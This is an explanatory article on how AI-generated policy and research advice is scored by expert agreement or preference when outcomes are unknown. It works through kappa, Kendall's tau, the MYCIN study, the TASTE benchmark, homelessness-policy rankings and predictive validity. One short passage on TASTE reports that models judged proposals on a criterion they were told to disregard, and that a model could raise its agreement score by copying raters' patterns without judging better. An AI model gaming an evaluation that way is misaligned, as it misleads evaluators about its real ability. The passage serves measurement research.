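# Rating AI Strategic and Policy Advice by Expert Agreement or Preference

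## How advice is scored when its results are unknown

Governments and companies increasingly ask AI systems for advice, such as a forecast, a research plan or a recommended course of action. The most direct test of advice is what happens after someone follows it. A forecast of tomorrow's rain can be checked tomorrow, but the results of a housing programme or a negotiating position may take decades to appear, and may still be hard to separate from the effects of other events.

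Evaluators therefore often score advice by whether raters agree with it or prefer it to an alternative. The raters are either experts in the field or AI models standing in for experts. Researchers have built tests of this kind for homelessness policy, executive decisions and AI safety research, among other fields. The resulting percentages and correlations measure opinions formed before the outcome is known, though they look much like marks on an exam with known answers. They don't show how well those opinions predict the outcome.

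### Why outcomes are missing

The most obvious reason results are unknown is delay. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues went back in 2022 to forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. The 25-year forecasts from 1997 had only just become possible to score. The same exercise included questions about nuclear war over 50 and 100 years, and the last of them will not resolve until 2097. Such long delays also discourage data collection. Few people expected forecasters to show any skill at 25 years, so the researchers asked such questions only sporadically and had small samples three decades later.

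A policy can also look like a failure for years before its benefits appear. Between 1994 and 1998 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development enrolled 4,604 poor families in Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered a randomly selected group of them vouchers for moving to neighbourhoods with little poverty. Early studies found better health among the adults but no significant effect on the earnings of adults or older youths. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, later linked the families to tax records. Among children under 13 at the start, those whose families used the voucher had incomes in their mid-twenties about 31% above the control group's average. When Chetty and colleagues used only data up to 2008 and grouped children of all ages together, they detected no economic effect on children. An evaluator who judged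 a recommendation for vouchers by incomes in 2008 would have marked it wrong.

That experiment could eventually give an answer because thousands of families took part and some received no voucher. But a government signs a particular treaty only once, and nobody observes what would have happened if it had refused. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Problem of causal inference*, a textbook section, illustrates it with a patient named Joyce, who receives the standard treatment and lives another four years. Her doctors will never learn that she would have lived only one more year with the new surgery. A trial with many patients can compare groups, but there are rarely groups of strategic decisions to compare.

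When the results of advice are unknown, people rely on their beliefs about what would have happened otherwise. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a series of talks on forecasting, Tetlock (2015) recalled asking experts in the early 1990s whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had not been president. Conservatives tended to think so, while liberals did not. The answers followed political ideology so closely that the question could have been used in a questionnaire to measure it. The experts all knew that the Soviet Union had collapsed, but this did not settle whether Reagan's policy had been good advice.

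Organisations that make many similar decisions see more outcomes, but only for the options they took. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a company that wanted to compare an AI system with its human loan officers. Repayment records showed whether borrowers defaulted on loans that the officers approved and the system would have refused, but there were no records for applications that the officers refused and the system would have approved. Suppose that, out of 100 applications, the system would have approved 15 that the officers refused. The company's data would be consistent with all 15 applicants repaying or all 15 defaulting. D'Amour explains that the uncertainty about how the system compares with the officers grows in proportion to the share of such cases. This difficulty, known as the selective labels problem, also applies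 to policy advice, and it is most severe when an adviser recommends something the organisation would not otherwise have done.

In some fields people also dispute what would count as success. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that a government may pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival at once, so defining success is "partly a political act". Two raters who knew all the consequences of the advice could still disagree about it. Pozniak and Sania suggest breaking foreign-policy work into bounded tasks and checking the intermediate steps, which makes some parts easier to score but not the final judgment.

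### Matching an expert's choice

The simplest scoring format compares a system's answers to multiple-choice questions with an expert's. The expert's choice, or the joint choice of several experts, is called the expert label and serves as the answer key. A system that picks the expert's option on 14 of 20 questions has a percentage agreement of 70%. The same calculation for two experts who answer independently gives their inter-rater agreement, which helps show whether 70% is high or low.

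Raw percentages flatter raters who could have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* sets out, the formula is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement one would expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two experts each accept 90 of 100 policy proposals and reject the rest, and they give the same verdict on 84. Two raters who accepted 90% of proposals at random would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so the experts' 84% agreement is only slightly above the 82% expected by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each expert had accepted 50 proposals and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

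The result depends on what "chance" means, which *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains with coins. The calculation above treats each rater as an unfair coin, weighted to match how often that rater accepts. Another version treats every rater as a fair coin, so chance agreement is always 50% and the two experts who accept nearly everything also score 0.68. Anyone comparing kappas from different evaluations needs to know which version each one used. For scale, *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.589 between experts who marked whether answers met a list of criteria.

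### Comparing rankings

A first choice leaves out what a rater thought of the other options. Some evaluators therefore ask for a full ranking, and Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, did so for homelessness policies, telling their experts that there was no single correct answer. The usual measure of similarity between two rankings is Kendall's tau. It goes through every pair of options and asks whether both raters put them in the same order:

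τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose two experts rank four housing policies: rent vouchers, new public housing, legal aid against eviction, and emergency shelters. The first expert ranks them in that order, and the second swaps the last two. Four policies make six pairs. The experts agree on the order of five pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

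Tau gives every pair the same weight, which may not suit a decision-maker who can fund only one policy. If the second expert had instead swapped the top two, ranking the policies 2-1-3-4, tau would again be 0.67, although the experts would now recommend different policies. Conversely, rankings of 1-2-3-4 and 1-4-3-2 share a first choice but have a tau of 0. Tau is also coarse with only four options, because the next possible value below 1 is 0.67, which results from a single swap of neighbours. An average over many questions is more informative than the figure for any one.

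### Preferences, rubrics and model judges

When advice is a research plan or a long memo rather than a choice among fixed options, evaluators often show a rater two texts and ask which is better. This is called a preference rating, and it needs no answer key because a system's score can be the share of comparisons its texts win. A winning text may still be bad, since it only has to be better than the other one. Evaluators can also have the AI system choose between the two texts and count how often it agrees with experts. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) do this in *TASTE* with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, arguing that only human judgment can serve as the standard for the tasks that are hardest to verify.

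A rubric breaks quality into parts. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tested six leading AI models on decisions that European executives face, experts scored each response from 1 to 5 on five attributes. One was communication, meaning whether the response worked towards a recommendation and was structured and concise enough for an executive. The experts also marked each item on a question-specific checklist as a hit, a partial hit or a miss, and then ranked all the responses by preference. These measures can disagree, since a response might hit every item on the checklist and still rank below one that the experts found wiser or better written.

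Expert time is expensive, so an AI model often does the rating instead. This model judge can choose between two texts, rank several or apply a rubric. In *PRBench*, experts wrote the criteria and a model judged whether each answer met them. *PolicyLLM* (2026) used a model with a points rubric to score open-ended answers about public policy. Developers usually check a model judge against human experts, which produces a second agreement score. This score also depends on how agreement is defined. *PolicyLLM* counts the model and the expert as agreeing when their scores are within one point of each other.

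An older method compares the wording of a recommendation with a reference text. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) used both this method and model judges to score AI-written policy recommendations. The recommendations scored low on word overlap, but the model judges found them largely consistent with the reference. A good recommendation can score low on word overlap because it is worded differently, so the low scores may be weak evidence about quality. Both methods score recommendations against an earlier text, without considering outcomes.

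### The MYCIN evaluation

Scoring advice by expert agreement is older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections using knowledge drawn from specialists and the medical literature. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a later account of the project by its developers, explains why they did not judge MYCIN's advice by whether patients recovered. Some patients die of a severe infection despite the best available treatment, and others improve on the wrong drug. The laboratory may also eventually find a bacterium that no competent physician would have expected. The developers therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with experts, "even if both MYCIN and the experts turned out to be wrong".

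The developers' first two evaluations produced approval ratings of about 75%. They were disappointed, because they had hoped for 90% before any clinical use, but they did not know how human specialists would score on the same test. The raters also knew that they were judging a computer, and some of their comments were more about the proper place of computers in medicine than about the prescriptions.

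The third evaluation dealt with both problems. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) took ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records and collected ten prescriptions for each. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the others came from five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, without knowing that a program had written any of them. They noted what they would have prescribed and rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

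*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an edited reprint of the article, includes the full table. The specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student. No human prescriber scored higher than MYCIN, although it led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. Most of the specialists approved of MYCIN's prescription in seven of the ten cases, the same number as for the treatment the patients had actually received.

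The specialists often disagreed with each other. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the eight specialists prescribed only penicillin, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a random pair of specialists gave the same verdict on a prescription 59.1% of the time. Since they accepted 53.5% of prescriptions overall, they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance. A version of kappa for several raters, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly 0.18. With this much disagreement, the highest approval rating anyone could get was well below 100%, so MYCIN's 65% looks better than it would on an ordinary exam.

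Yu and colleagues could not measure how patients fared under MYCIN's advice, because the patients had already received their treatment. They did check whether each prescription covered the microbe later found to have caused the infection. MYCIN's prescriptions did so in all ten cases, as did those of the faculty member whom the specialists rated lowest, at 42.5%, while those of the highest-rated faculty member failed to in one case. Coverage and the specialists' ratings therefore put the prescribers in different orders, but ten cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and coverage is an incomplete test because a physician can achieve it by prescribing more drugs than the patient needs.

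In 1979, Yu and colleagues reported that eight specialists, judging blind, had rated MYCIN's prescriptions at least as highly as those written by Stanford's own experts. They listed the program's effect on patient care among the questions that remained open, so a physician who read the article still had to infer whether patients would do better if physicians followed the program. Anyone who reads that an AI system's policy advice matches the experts' advice, or that raters prefer it, is in much the same position and has to infer whether following it would lead to better results.

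## What agreement among experts shows

Most patients will trust a recommendation for an antibiotic more if two doctors make it separately than if only one does, because two doctors seem unlikely to make the same mistake. A little algebra shows when this reasoning works and how heavily it depends on the doctors' mistakes being unrelated.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and each of two experts answers correctly with probability p. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one expert makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The experts agree when both are right, which has probability p², and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)²:

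agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two experts who are each right 80% of the time will both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68), which is why a second opinion is reassuring.

An evaluator usually knows how often the experts agree and wants to know how accurate they are. Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

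Agreement of 53% then implies accuracy of about 62%, agreement of 68% implies 80%, and agreement of 77% implies 87%. The experts' accuracy is higher than their agreement rate because a mistake by just one of them makes them disagree.

The calculation assumes that the experts do better than chance, since two people who were right only 20% of the time would also agree on 68% of questions. It also assumes that they are equally accurate. An expert who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 80% of the time agree on 77% of questions, as do two experts who are each right 87% of the time.

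Shared errors weaken the inference more. Suppose two experts answer 100 questions, and on 28 of them both hold the same false belief, perhaps because they learned it from the same textbook. On the other 72 they are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on all of those 28 and on about 49 of the rest, or 77% in total. The formula would put their accuracy at 87%, but it is 58%. Consulting a third expert who had read the same textbook would make the wrong answers look even more reliable.

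Experts can also share an error because they have all seen the same incomplete evidence. Economists who judged the American housing-voucher experiment in 2008, before the benefits for younger children emerged, could have reasoned carefully, agreed and still been wrong.

The rate at which two experts agree limits how high or low their average accuracy can be, even if their answers are not independent. When they give different answers to a two-option question, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy is therefore highest if they are right whenever they agree, and lowest if they are wrong whenever they agree.

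| Agreement | Accuracy if errors are independent | Possible average accuracy if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 23.5% to 76.5% |
| 68% | 80% | 16% to 84% |
| 77% | 87% | 11.5% to 88.5% |

Low agreement can therefore prove more about experts' accuracy than high agreement can. Experts who agree on only 53% of such questions must be wrong at least 23.5% of the time on average, whatever the reasons for their mistakes. If they agreed on 99%, they could be nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

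### How TASTE produced its labels

TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety research proposals, shows how hard it can be to get experts to agree. Baig and colleagues published it in August 2026 to test whether AI models could judge such proposals. They argue that safety researchers may need to automate their own work to keep pace with AI development, and that choosing a poor project can waste a lot of time.

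The study began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship programme at Anthropic, an AI company. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, inferred questions that might have motivated those proposals and then wrote new proposals in response. One question was what research would help when a safety test keeps showing strong defences but new kinds of attack succeed in real use. The final set contained 135 AI-written proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

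Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated the proposals. For each question, four of them scored every proposal from 1 (comparable to typical language model output) to 5 (comparable to a proposal from a full-time safety researcher) and marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements before revising its scores.

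To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This was sensible, because two people who have just persuaded each other will agree more even if neither has become more accurate. But the comparison could not remove errors that all ten researchers already shared. All ten came from just two organisations, a fellowship programme and a research centre, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers' views may not represent the field.

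Researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% of the time after them, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only judgments made with strong confidence after discussion showed clear agreement, at 68%. Agreement fell from 49% to 42% for judgments made with medium confidence, and from 56% to 46% for those made with weak confidence.

The rise from 53% to 68% comes partly from discarding the judgments researchers were less sure of, because judgments made with strong confidence already had 59% agreement before any discussion. The further rise to 68% may come from discussion, but the two figures are based on 76 and 65 comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance.

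Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which the confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. For proposals answering the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left fewer than 20 comparisons. To get more, they also paired proposals written for different questions, where the same requirement raised agreement from 64% to 79%. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The expert label for each pair is one researcher's preference.

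The final agreement figure was 77%. In many pairs, no other researcher had read both proposals, so Baig and colleagues randomly picked a score for each proposal from the researchers who had read it, and checked whether the higher-scoring proposal matched the label. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. They think 77% is slightly too low, because two people may use the five-point scale differently.

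If the researchers were equally accurate and their errors were independent, 77% agreement would mean that each picked the better proposal about 87% of the time. They probably weren't equally accurate, because the researcher who supplied the label had to be confident and see a large difference, while those who checked it did not have to be confident or see one. With independent errors, the labels might be 95% accurate and the other researchers 80%, which would also produce 77% agreement. If the researchers shared mistaken ideas about which projects would work, both accuracies could be much lower.

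### How AI models scored on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models, which matched the labels between 41% and 60% of the time. The best was Fable 5, another Anthropic model. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so most of the models could have been guessing. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60% and the worst about 40%, which is close to the actual range.

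Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved with extra reasoning in both tests. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the estimate for human researchers is also larger than the margin of error would readily explain. However, the 92 pairs overlap, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated pairs would.

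Part of that gap comes from the models focusing on how well a proposal answered its question, although they and the researchers had the same instructions not to. The models based 42% of their explanations on the question when both proposals answered the same one, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different ones. Hiding the question improved the models' scores by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs affected.

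Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the other 74 pairs. Since it matched 60% overall, it must have matched only about a quarter of the labels on those 18, which would be unusual for a model that was guessing. More likely, it was consistently rewarding something the researchers had been asked to disregard. That is a failure to follow instructions, but someone deciding which proposal to fund might well care whether the proposal answered the question.

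A model can also raise its agreement score without judging research any better. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, the models often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. This helped some models and not others. A model that learned the patterns well could predict what those ten people would choose without being able to predict which project would succeed. For this reason, Baig and colleagues left the examples out of the main test.

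Baig and colleagues report that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Critics have objected that the comparison is uneven because the researchers discussed the proposals with a colleague before settling on their scores, while each model worked alone. One reply is that a model can reconsider its answer as it reasons, and evaluators can let it reason for longer. Longer reasoning helped Fable 5, but most of the other models did not improve consistently. The results support the narrower conclusion that the models matched the labels less often than researchers who had discussed the proposals in pairs. They don't show how a model would compare with one researcher working alone.

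Critics also think that neither the people nor the models had enough time and information to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading three proposals for each of five questions and another hour discussing them, which comes to ten minutes per proposal. A researcher with a whole day might look up earlier work and reach a different view, so the labels may reflect first impressions more than settled judgments.

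Models look much stronger on a test of a related skill that uses experimental results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested 20 AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Sherburn compared how much computing power the models and the best attempts by human experts needed to reach a given result. The top model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

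The two tests measure different abilities. In TASTE, a model judges which of two untested proposals is better, while in TasteVal it is given the problem and can learn from each experiment. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, so a low score on TASTE is weak evidence about research ability in general. Some of the models' choices on TASTE may also have been better than the labels, but nobody has carried out the 50 proposals to find out.

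### What filtering for agreement leaves out

A benchmark needs some filtering because pairs of proposals that split researchers evenly can't distinguish good judgment from bad. The expert label on such a pair depends mostly on who happened to supply it, and a model with excellent judgment would match it only about half the time. Baig and colleagues kept pairs on which a researcher was confident and saw a large difference, and other researchers were more likely to agree with the resulting labels.

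Because of this filtering, the benchmark covers an unusual group of decisions. After the discussions, 288 of the 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question involved judgments of weak or medium confidence, and on those the researchers agreed no more often than chance. A funder choosing between proposals would probably face many similar cases. For an ordinary pair of proposals answering the same question, 49% is a better estimate of how often two researchers would agree than the filtered benchmark's 77%.

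Filtering out hard pairs can also make experts look more accurate without improving their judgment. Suppose researchers agree on 90% of easy pairs and 50% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. Overall agreement is 70%, but removing the hard pairs raises it to 90%. If an organisation then relied on the researchers, or on a model trained to match them, for its hardest choices, it would be relying on a figure measured only on easy ones.

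Such filtering may disadvantage unconventional proposals most. If one researcher sees promise in an idea that three colleagues dismiss, a benchmark that required unanimity would drop it, even if the lone supporter were right. TASTE is less strict because it can keep a pair when other researchers disagree with the confident one. But a researcher who likes an unfamiliar idea may feel less sure about it, and the confidence filter would then remove the pair.

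An AI model had also filtered the proposals before any researcher saw them. Baig and colleagues generated 80 candidates for each question and used several rounds of best-of-n selection, which means producing several versions and keeping the one rated highest, in this case by Opus 4.6. This probably removed the obviously weak candidates, so the remaining differences may have been hard for an AI model to detect. The models' low scores may therefore be only weak evidence of whether they can reject a plainly bad proposal.

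### Homelessness policy in three cities

TASTE tried to find questions on which experts agree. The homelessness benchmark instead asked experts to rank policies after telling them that no answer was uniquely correct. For that benchmark, Le Coz and colleagues recruited two experts each for Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend, Indiana. The experts were scholars who worked in or with local non-profit organisations. For each of ten local scenarios, they ranked four policies that such an organisation might adopt, as did OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

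The table shows the share of scenarios in which the same policy ranked first, and Kendall's tau, which measures how similar the full rankings were. The model's figures are averages over the two experts in each city.

| City | Same top choice: GPT-4.1 and experts | Same top choice: the two experts | Tau: GPT-4.1 and experts | Tau: the two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
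| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Two people choosing at random among four policies would pick the same one 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 matched the experts' first choices more often than that in every city, and at least as often as the experts matched each other's. In Johannesburg, however, the two experts' full rankings resembled each other more than the model's resembled theirs.

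In South Bend, GPT-4.1 agreed with the two experts far more than they agreed with each other. This was possible because a model can match one expert even when the two choose different policies. The experts chose the same policy in only two of the ten scenarios. A model that matched both of them in those two and one of them in the other eight would average 60%, the highest score possible. GPT-4.1's 50% was close to that maximum, and reaching it did not require special insight into which expert was right.

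Ten scenarios per city are also few. Two experts choosing at random would agree on at least five of the ten about 8% of the time. Across all three cities, the experts chose the same top policy in 12 of 30 scenarios, or 40%, while the model's choices matched theirs 52% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4.1's recommendations were within the normal range of expert opinion, but six experts are too few to establish that range with much confidence.

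Le Coz and colleagues also used ten general scenarios that did not mention a city. Experts from different cities agreed on the top policy in only 33% of these, and their rankings had an average tau of 0.07, close to the 0 expected for unrelated rankings. GPT-4.1 matched the South Bend expert in 60% of the general scenarios, the Barcelona expert in 40% and the Johannesburg expert in 20%. This could mean that the model learned an American view of homelessness from its training data, but Le Coz and colleagues warn that the experts' own policy philosophies may explain the difference, and one expert per city is too few to tell which explanation is right.

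GPT-4.1 also more often chose policies that protected life, health and physical safety, while the experts more often chose ones that helped people plan their own lives or belong to a community, such as skills training and peer support. In a South Bend scenario about people living in their vehicles, GPT-4.1 recommended a monitored car park where they could stay safely, but the expert preferred grants to help them move into stable rooms.

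Le Coz and colleagues simulated three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert had chosen differently, to compare the policies by something other than opinion. The simulation followed 80 virtual people for the equivalent of two months and tracked four kinds of need: physical needs, safety, belonging and self-esteem. The model's policies scored slightly higher than the expert's on all four in all three scenarios. Some margins were tiny. In one scenario, safety rose by 0.031 under the model's policy and by 0.030 under the expert's. The largest difference was in belonging, which rose by 0.021 under one of the model's policies and fell by 0.036 under the expert's alternative.

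These figures are much weaker evidence than results from real policies. Another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted how each policy would change the simulated people's behaviour. If it wrongly predicted that a policy would isolate people, the simulation would give that policy a lower score for belonging. The exercise therefore resembles having a second AI model assess the policies, then simulating what its assessment implies. Two simulated months may also be too short to show the benefits of job training or a move into permanent housing.

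### Disagreements about facts and values

Two advisers may recommend different policies because they expect different results or because they want different results. Suppose a city can pay for either a winter shelter or permanent flats, and both advisers expect the shelter to take in 100 people until spring and the flats to house 30 people permanently. If one recommends the shelter and the other the flats, they disagree about values, and counting the residents later won't show that either was wrong. If instead both advisers care most about permanent housing, but one thinks planning disputes will stop the flats from being built, they disagree about facts, and the city can eventually learn who was right.

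The discussions between TASTE's raters contained both kinds of disagreement, along with some simple mistakes. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort the causes:

- In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations.
- In 21% they gave different weight to a project's importance, novelty and chances of making progress.
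- In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing.
- In 9% one of them did not know about relevant earlier work.
- In 5% it was unclear how far the proposal answered its question.
- The remaining 19% had other causes.

Nearly a third of the disagreements (the 23% and the 9%) were about facts that experiments or a literature search might settle. Only about a fifth were clearly about priorities, and some of those may also have involved facts, since the importance of a safety problem depends partly on how future AI systems will behave. Better writing and more careful reading could have prevented another quarter or slightly less.

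When experts disagree about facts, it makes sense to ask how accurate they are, and the formula for estimating accuracy from agreement can help if their errors are independent. Baig and colleagues recommend reducing such disagreements by asking researchers to judge only proposals in their own narrow areas. These specialists would probably know more of the earlier work and have better-informed expectations, but they would also be more likely to have trained with the same people and absorbed the same assumptions. Agreement could rise because the raters were more accurate or because they shared more errors, and an evaluator would need some results from the proposals to tell which.

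When experts disagree about values, there may be no correct answer. If 80% of experts prefer the flats because they value permanence, this shows how common the preference is among those experts. It doesn't show that they are 80% likely to be right, or that the city's residents share the preference. The people who would live in the shelter or the flats might have different priorities, and so might the people paying for them.

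Agreement can still be what a decision-maker needs. If a council wants a policy that reflects residents' priorities, a close match between an AI model's ranking and those of a representative group of residents is important evidence, and the council can get it without waiting for results. The council would still need to know whether the policy would do what the residents expected, because a poll showing that they want permanent flats can't show whether the builders will finish on time.

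Most policy advice combines factual and value judgments. Le Coz and colleagues asked their experts to draw on local knowledge and ethical considerations, so a single ranking reflects both. The South Bend expert who preferred grants to a car park may have expected the grants to house many people, or may have valued permanent homes highly even if only a few people got them. GPT-4.1 may have differed from the expert on either point, and the agreement score would be the same. A city could investigate how many people the grants would house by trying them, but it would have to decide for itself how much it values permanent homes.

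Advisers who recommend the same policy can still disagree about both what will happen and what matters. One adviser may support the flats because she expects them to house 60 people. Another may expect them to house 30 but support them because he thinks permanent homes matter most. Their agreement score on this question would be perfect, but if the council later learned that the flats had room for only 30 people, the first adviser would switch to the shelter and the second would not. An evaluator could discover this disagreement by asking each adviser to predict the number of people housed before choosing a policy, or by having raters assess the advisers' arguments as well as their conclusions.

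## Whether highly rated plans turn out better

A council that asks ten experts to choose between two housing plans needs to know how often the plans such experts prefer have worked better in the past, so that it can decide how much weight to give their preference. Predictive validity is how well ratings given beforehand predict outcomes. Researchers measure it by having raters score a set of plans and other people carry them out, then comparing the scores with the results. Carrying out the plans is expensive, so few studies of AI advice have done it.

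### Measuring predictive validity

The usual measure is a correlation, r. It is 1 if the results rise exactly in step with the ratings, 0 if the ratings carry no information about the results, and −1 if better ratings go with worse results in the same exact way. Someone choosing between two plans may find it easier to think about the chance that the higher-rated one turns out better. If ratings and results both follow a bell curve, that chance is

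chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.2 gives 56%, only slightly better than a coin toss. A correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, and 0.8 gives 80%.

Comparing the experts' average score with the average result can be misleading, because it doesn't show whether the better plans were rated higher. Suppose experts score three plans 5, 6 and 7 out of ten, and the results on the same scale are 3, 4 and 5. The experts were too optimistic about every plan, but the correlation between scores and results is 1, and a funder who chose the plan they rated highest would have chosen the best one. If the results were instead 7, 6 and 5, the experts' average would be right, but the plan they rated highest would be the worst.

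A funder who carries out only the top-rated plans never learns how the rejected ones would have done, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. A fair test of whether highly rated plans turn out better therefore has to include some low-rated plans.

### Carrying out 43 research ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas that other experts had already rated. The ideas came from an experiment the same three published in 2024, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, in which reviewers compared proposals by human experts with those by an AI system without knowing which were which. The reviewers judged the AI ideas significantly more novel. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or factual errors.

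In the 2025 study, each researcher named some preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea on one of them, so researchers could not choose the ideas that looked best. Nineteen received human ideas and 24 received AI ideas. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. A further 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, with four or five reviewers per project, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

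The table shows the average scores out of ten before and after the experiments.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterwards. Reviewers initially rated the expected effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.00 and the human ideas at 4.83. After the experiments, the AI ideas' effectiveness score fell to 4.13, while the human ideas' score barely changed. On the scale used for the finished projects, 5 meant mixed results and 3 meant that a method was mostly no better than existing ones.

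There is strong evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further, with p-values of 0.025 or less for all four scores, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas ended up worse. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. However, five reviews of one project provide little evidence about how other projects would turn out. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the final differences was significant.

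A funder could not have relied on the early scores to pick the ideas that would score higher later. The correlation between early and late scores for effectiveness was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For the overall score, it was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. AI ideas rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting as papers, with a correlation of −0.32, the furthest from zero of any measure.

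These correlations are too imprecise to show that the early ratings were useless, and even the −0.32 could be due to chance. With 24 ideas, a correlation of 0.17 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.54. By the formula above, that range means the higher-rated of two AI ideas would turn out more effective between 42% and 68% of the time.

Random variation in the scores also hides some of whatever insight the reviewers had. A standard formula for this is

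observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of early scores × reliability of late scores)

where reliability is the correlation between the scores of two independent panels rating the same ideas. If the true correlation were 0.5 and both reliabilities were 0.5, researchers would observe only 0.25. More reviewers per idea would raise the reliability, so a larger panel might predict better. A funder who can afford only a few reviewers still has to work with the noisy scores.

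### Why the scores changed

Some AI proposals included experiments that were too expensive to run. One planned to have native speakers of several languages and experts on their cultures rate a model's answers, which was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The researcher who carried it out used a model judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved. In all, six AI ideas and no human ideas had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those six and found that the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

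The reviewers had also considered different things at the two stages. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote of an AI idea: "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". A reviewer could write that and still think the method would probably fail, so a high score for excitement need not be a prediction of success. Reviewers of the finished papers had results to judge, and they also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had rarely mentioned.

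The later scores were still expert ratings. The effectiveness score comes closest to measuring an outcome, because the reviewers could see whether a method had beaten the alternatives. The excitement and novelty scores depended more on judgment, and a different panel might have scored the same papers differently.

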